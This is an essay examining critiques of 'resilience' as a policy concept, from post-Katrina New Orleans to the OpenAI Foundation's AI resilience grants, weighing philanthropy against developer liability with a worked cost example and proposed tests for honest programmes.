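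Officials settled the grant formula and the demolitions years before the city published its resilience strategy in 2015, and they mostly argued in terms of property, crime and cost, so none of this shows that the idea of resilience caused the harm. The word "resilient" mattered more in how people described the survivors. The New Orleans lawyer Tracie Washington objected to being called resilient because "that means you can do something else to me".

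### What defenders reply

One reply is that governments mean different things by resilience. In *Governing insecurity*, Lentzos and Rose (2009) compared how France, Germany and the United Kingdom prepared for biological threats and found three approaches: contingency planning, protection and resilience. In *Varieties of Resilience*, Joseph compares France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and thinks the idea suits English-speaking countries best. The critique may therefore describe British and American policy better than policy elsewhere.

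Finland is a counterexample to the objection that governments will use household preparation as a reason to stop preparing themselves. Finns are expected to prepare at home, but Finnish law also requires the owners of large new buildings to provide shelters, and a state agency keeps emergency stocks. Wilton Park's *Strengthening national resilience* (2026), a report of a British policy discussion, presents Finland and Estonia as models.

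Pospisil (2016) found mostly mundane work on local emergencies even in Britain, and no retreat from state responsibility. Mykhnenko, in *Resilience: A Right-Wingers' Ploy?*, calls the danger of capture by the political right highly exaggerated. These replies are convincing against the claim that resilience is neoliberal by nature, but they don't answer the objection where a council has cut a town's rescue service.

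People in trouble also use the idea of resilience themselves. *Resilience is futile*, though critical of the concept, quotes a campaigner against fuel poverty who defends resilience because "we need some way to respond" to a society that makes people ill. A family that cannot heat its home needs a blanket this winter, even if the real remedy is a change in energy policy. In 2006, a planning commission in New Orleans suggested that some low-lying neighbourhoods might become parkland. Residents of one of them, Broadmoor, organised, wrote their own recovery plan and kept the neighbourhood. They used their capacity to cope to win a political fight, which the resilient subject in Evans and Reid's account could not have imagined doing.

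Defenders add that the concept includes transformation. *Resilience Thinking* (Folke, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) treats resilience, adaptability and transformability as its three central aspects. This answers the objection that resilience can only mean restoring the old order, but it does not protect anyone from a bad transformation, such as the one Broadmoor's residents were resisting. The broader meaning also strengthens the complaint that resilience is a buzzword, and Joseph thinks a precise definition is no longer possible. A more practical response is to ask a mayor who promises resilience which result would count as failure.

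### Adapting to a product

The objection that resilience naturalises hazards is stronger for AI than for floods, because identifiable developers decide what to build and release. A phrase such as "society must adapt to AI" leaves those decisions out. Once a model's weights are public, everyone else does have to adapt to it, much as they do to the weather. But the developer chose to publish those weights, and developers will have the same choice with the next model.

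Simons and colleagues, who used the concept of "societal resilience" to assess Microsoft, warn that it could become an "empty buzzword". They note that technology companies have used the word to promote both their philanthropy and their opposition to regulation. They also raise the objection that the concept can reinforce the belief that technology is inevitable and shift responsibility to people downstream, who then face pressure to "adjust".

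Britain's rules on payment fraud show that responsibility can move away from the victim. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to criminals, up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's firms splitting the cost. A grandmother deceived by a cloned voice would usually get her savings back, but the company that made the voice software would owe nothing under the rule.

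### Who pays for "AI resilience"?

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest funder to adopt the resilience label. It is a nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board, and after a restructuring in October 2025 it owned about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now leads the foundation's resilience work, sets out its programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He defines AI resilience as the "ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI" so that society can gain the most from it. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants in four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

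On a favourable reading, a developer is helping to pay for protection against harms that it helps to create. The programme covers prevention as well as teaching the public to cope. It includes research on keeping models under human control, independent institutions to evaluate them, and obstacles to obtaining materials for biological weapons. It also aims to protect organisations that cannot afford good cybersecurity. Few other funders would pay for this work on the same scale.

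A suspicious reader might say that OpenAI's owners are paying for an alternative to regulation. Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which societies made safer through fire departments, building codes and electrical standards. Many of those codes and standards are legally binding on builders and manufacturers. His list of what AI will require includes independent research, public infrastructure, industry coordination and new fields of expertise, but not legislation or liability. The Associated Press quotes the foundation as saying that his work concerns challenges that "inevitably arise from more capable AI". Even if they do, OpenAI helps decide how capable AI becomes. In March 2025 the company proposed that the US government override state AI laws and rely on a voluntary partnership with developers.

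Both readings can be right. Suppose a company's product does $100 million of harm a year to people outside the company. A $10 million gift to a charity would cut the harm to $60 million. If the company were liable, its cheapest option would be to spend $30 million making the product safer, which would cut the harm to $20 million, and to compensate the victims for the remaining harm.

| | Company pays | Victims bear | Total |
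|---|---|---|---|
| No gift, no liability | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Gift, no liability | $10 million | $60 million | $70 million |
| Liability | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |

Each dollar of the gift prevents four dollars of harm, so the charity is doing excellent work. But if the gift also persuaded legislators to delay a liability law by a year, it would save the company $40 million and leave victims $60 million worse off than under the law. This could happen without the donors intending it. Nothing in the foundation's programme shows that its grants have had such an effect, and the company's lobbying is not evidence of what the grants are for.

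### What the experts asked for

A 2026 survey suggests that many technology experts want resilience to mean something other than individual effort. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* reports the views of 386 experts canvassed by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Most said that traditional strategies of individual "grit" and adapting after the fact would not be enough. About 45% expected people to have little or no resilience to the changes the experts foresaw, while about half expected them to be somewhat or very resilient.

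More than 200 of the experts wrote essays, and many of them asked for institutions to act first. Their proposals included independent safety audits before release, liability for developers, bans on some uses, and a right to contest automated decisions. The law professor Fernando Barrio wrote that resilience must become "institutional, legal and collective" or it would remain fragile and unequal. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued that individuals need courts, regulators and ombudspersons because they cannot be expected to find errors in complex systems by themselves. Others were more confident in people, including the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who predicted that humanity's "remarkable coping capabilities" would make this its finest moment.

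The respondents were not a random sample, even of experts, so the percentages cannot settle how resilient people will be. The survey is better evidence of how experts use the word "resilience". Some use it to demand liability and bans, which is nearly the opposite of responsibilization and counts against the claim that the idea always serves the powerful. But a company that offers grants and a lawyer who wants the company held liable can both say they favour resilience, so their agreement on the word means little.

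### Tests for honest use

We can use four questions to tell a serious resilience programme from an evasion. Suppose the maker of voice-cloning software pays $5 million for classes that teach pensioners to ring their relatives back before sending money.

Any account of who pays for resilience should include the losses that remain. If the company spends $5 million a year on the classes and fraud committed with its software still costs pensioners $50 million a year, the pensioners are paying ten times as much as the company.

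Who decides depends partly on whether pensioners can change the programme. They might, for example, want the software to refuse to copy a voice without its owner's consent. Consulting them is little evidence that they can change anything. *Resilience as the policing of critique* cites Kevin Grove's view that criticism has turned from the "saboteur" of governance into its "motor", meaning that institutions absorb objections and carry on. An outsider could count how many objections led the company to change something it had wanted to keep.

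The company's spending and product will show whether it cuts prevention. If it drops its consent check in the same year that it opens the classes, it has moved work from its engineers to its victims. Keeping the check and adding the classes would protect pensioners better than either one alone.

Liability needs the closest attention, because training can weaken a victim's claim. A pensioner who is deceived after taking the class may be told she should have known better, and lose a refund that an untrained neighbour would receive. An honest sponsor would support a rule that attending a class never counts against a claimant.

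The OpenAI Foundation does fairly well on prevention, since model safety is one of its four areas. It pays for only part of the harm, as any donor would, and it chooses the grants itself. Its programme does not settle the question of liability. If OpenAI later cited the grants as a reason to reject a liability bill, that would be strong evidence for the suspicious reading. Grants to independent evaluators free to publish damaging findings about OpenAI's own models would be evidence against it.
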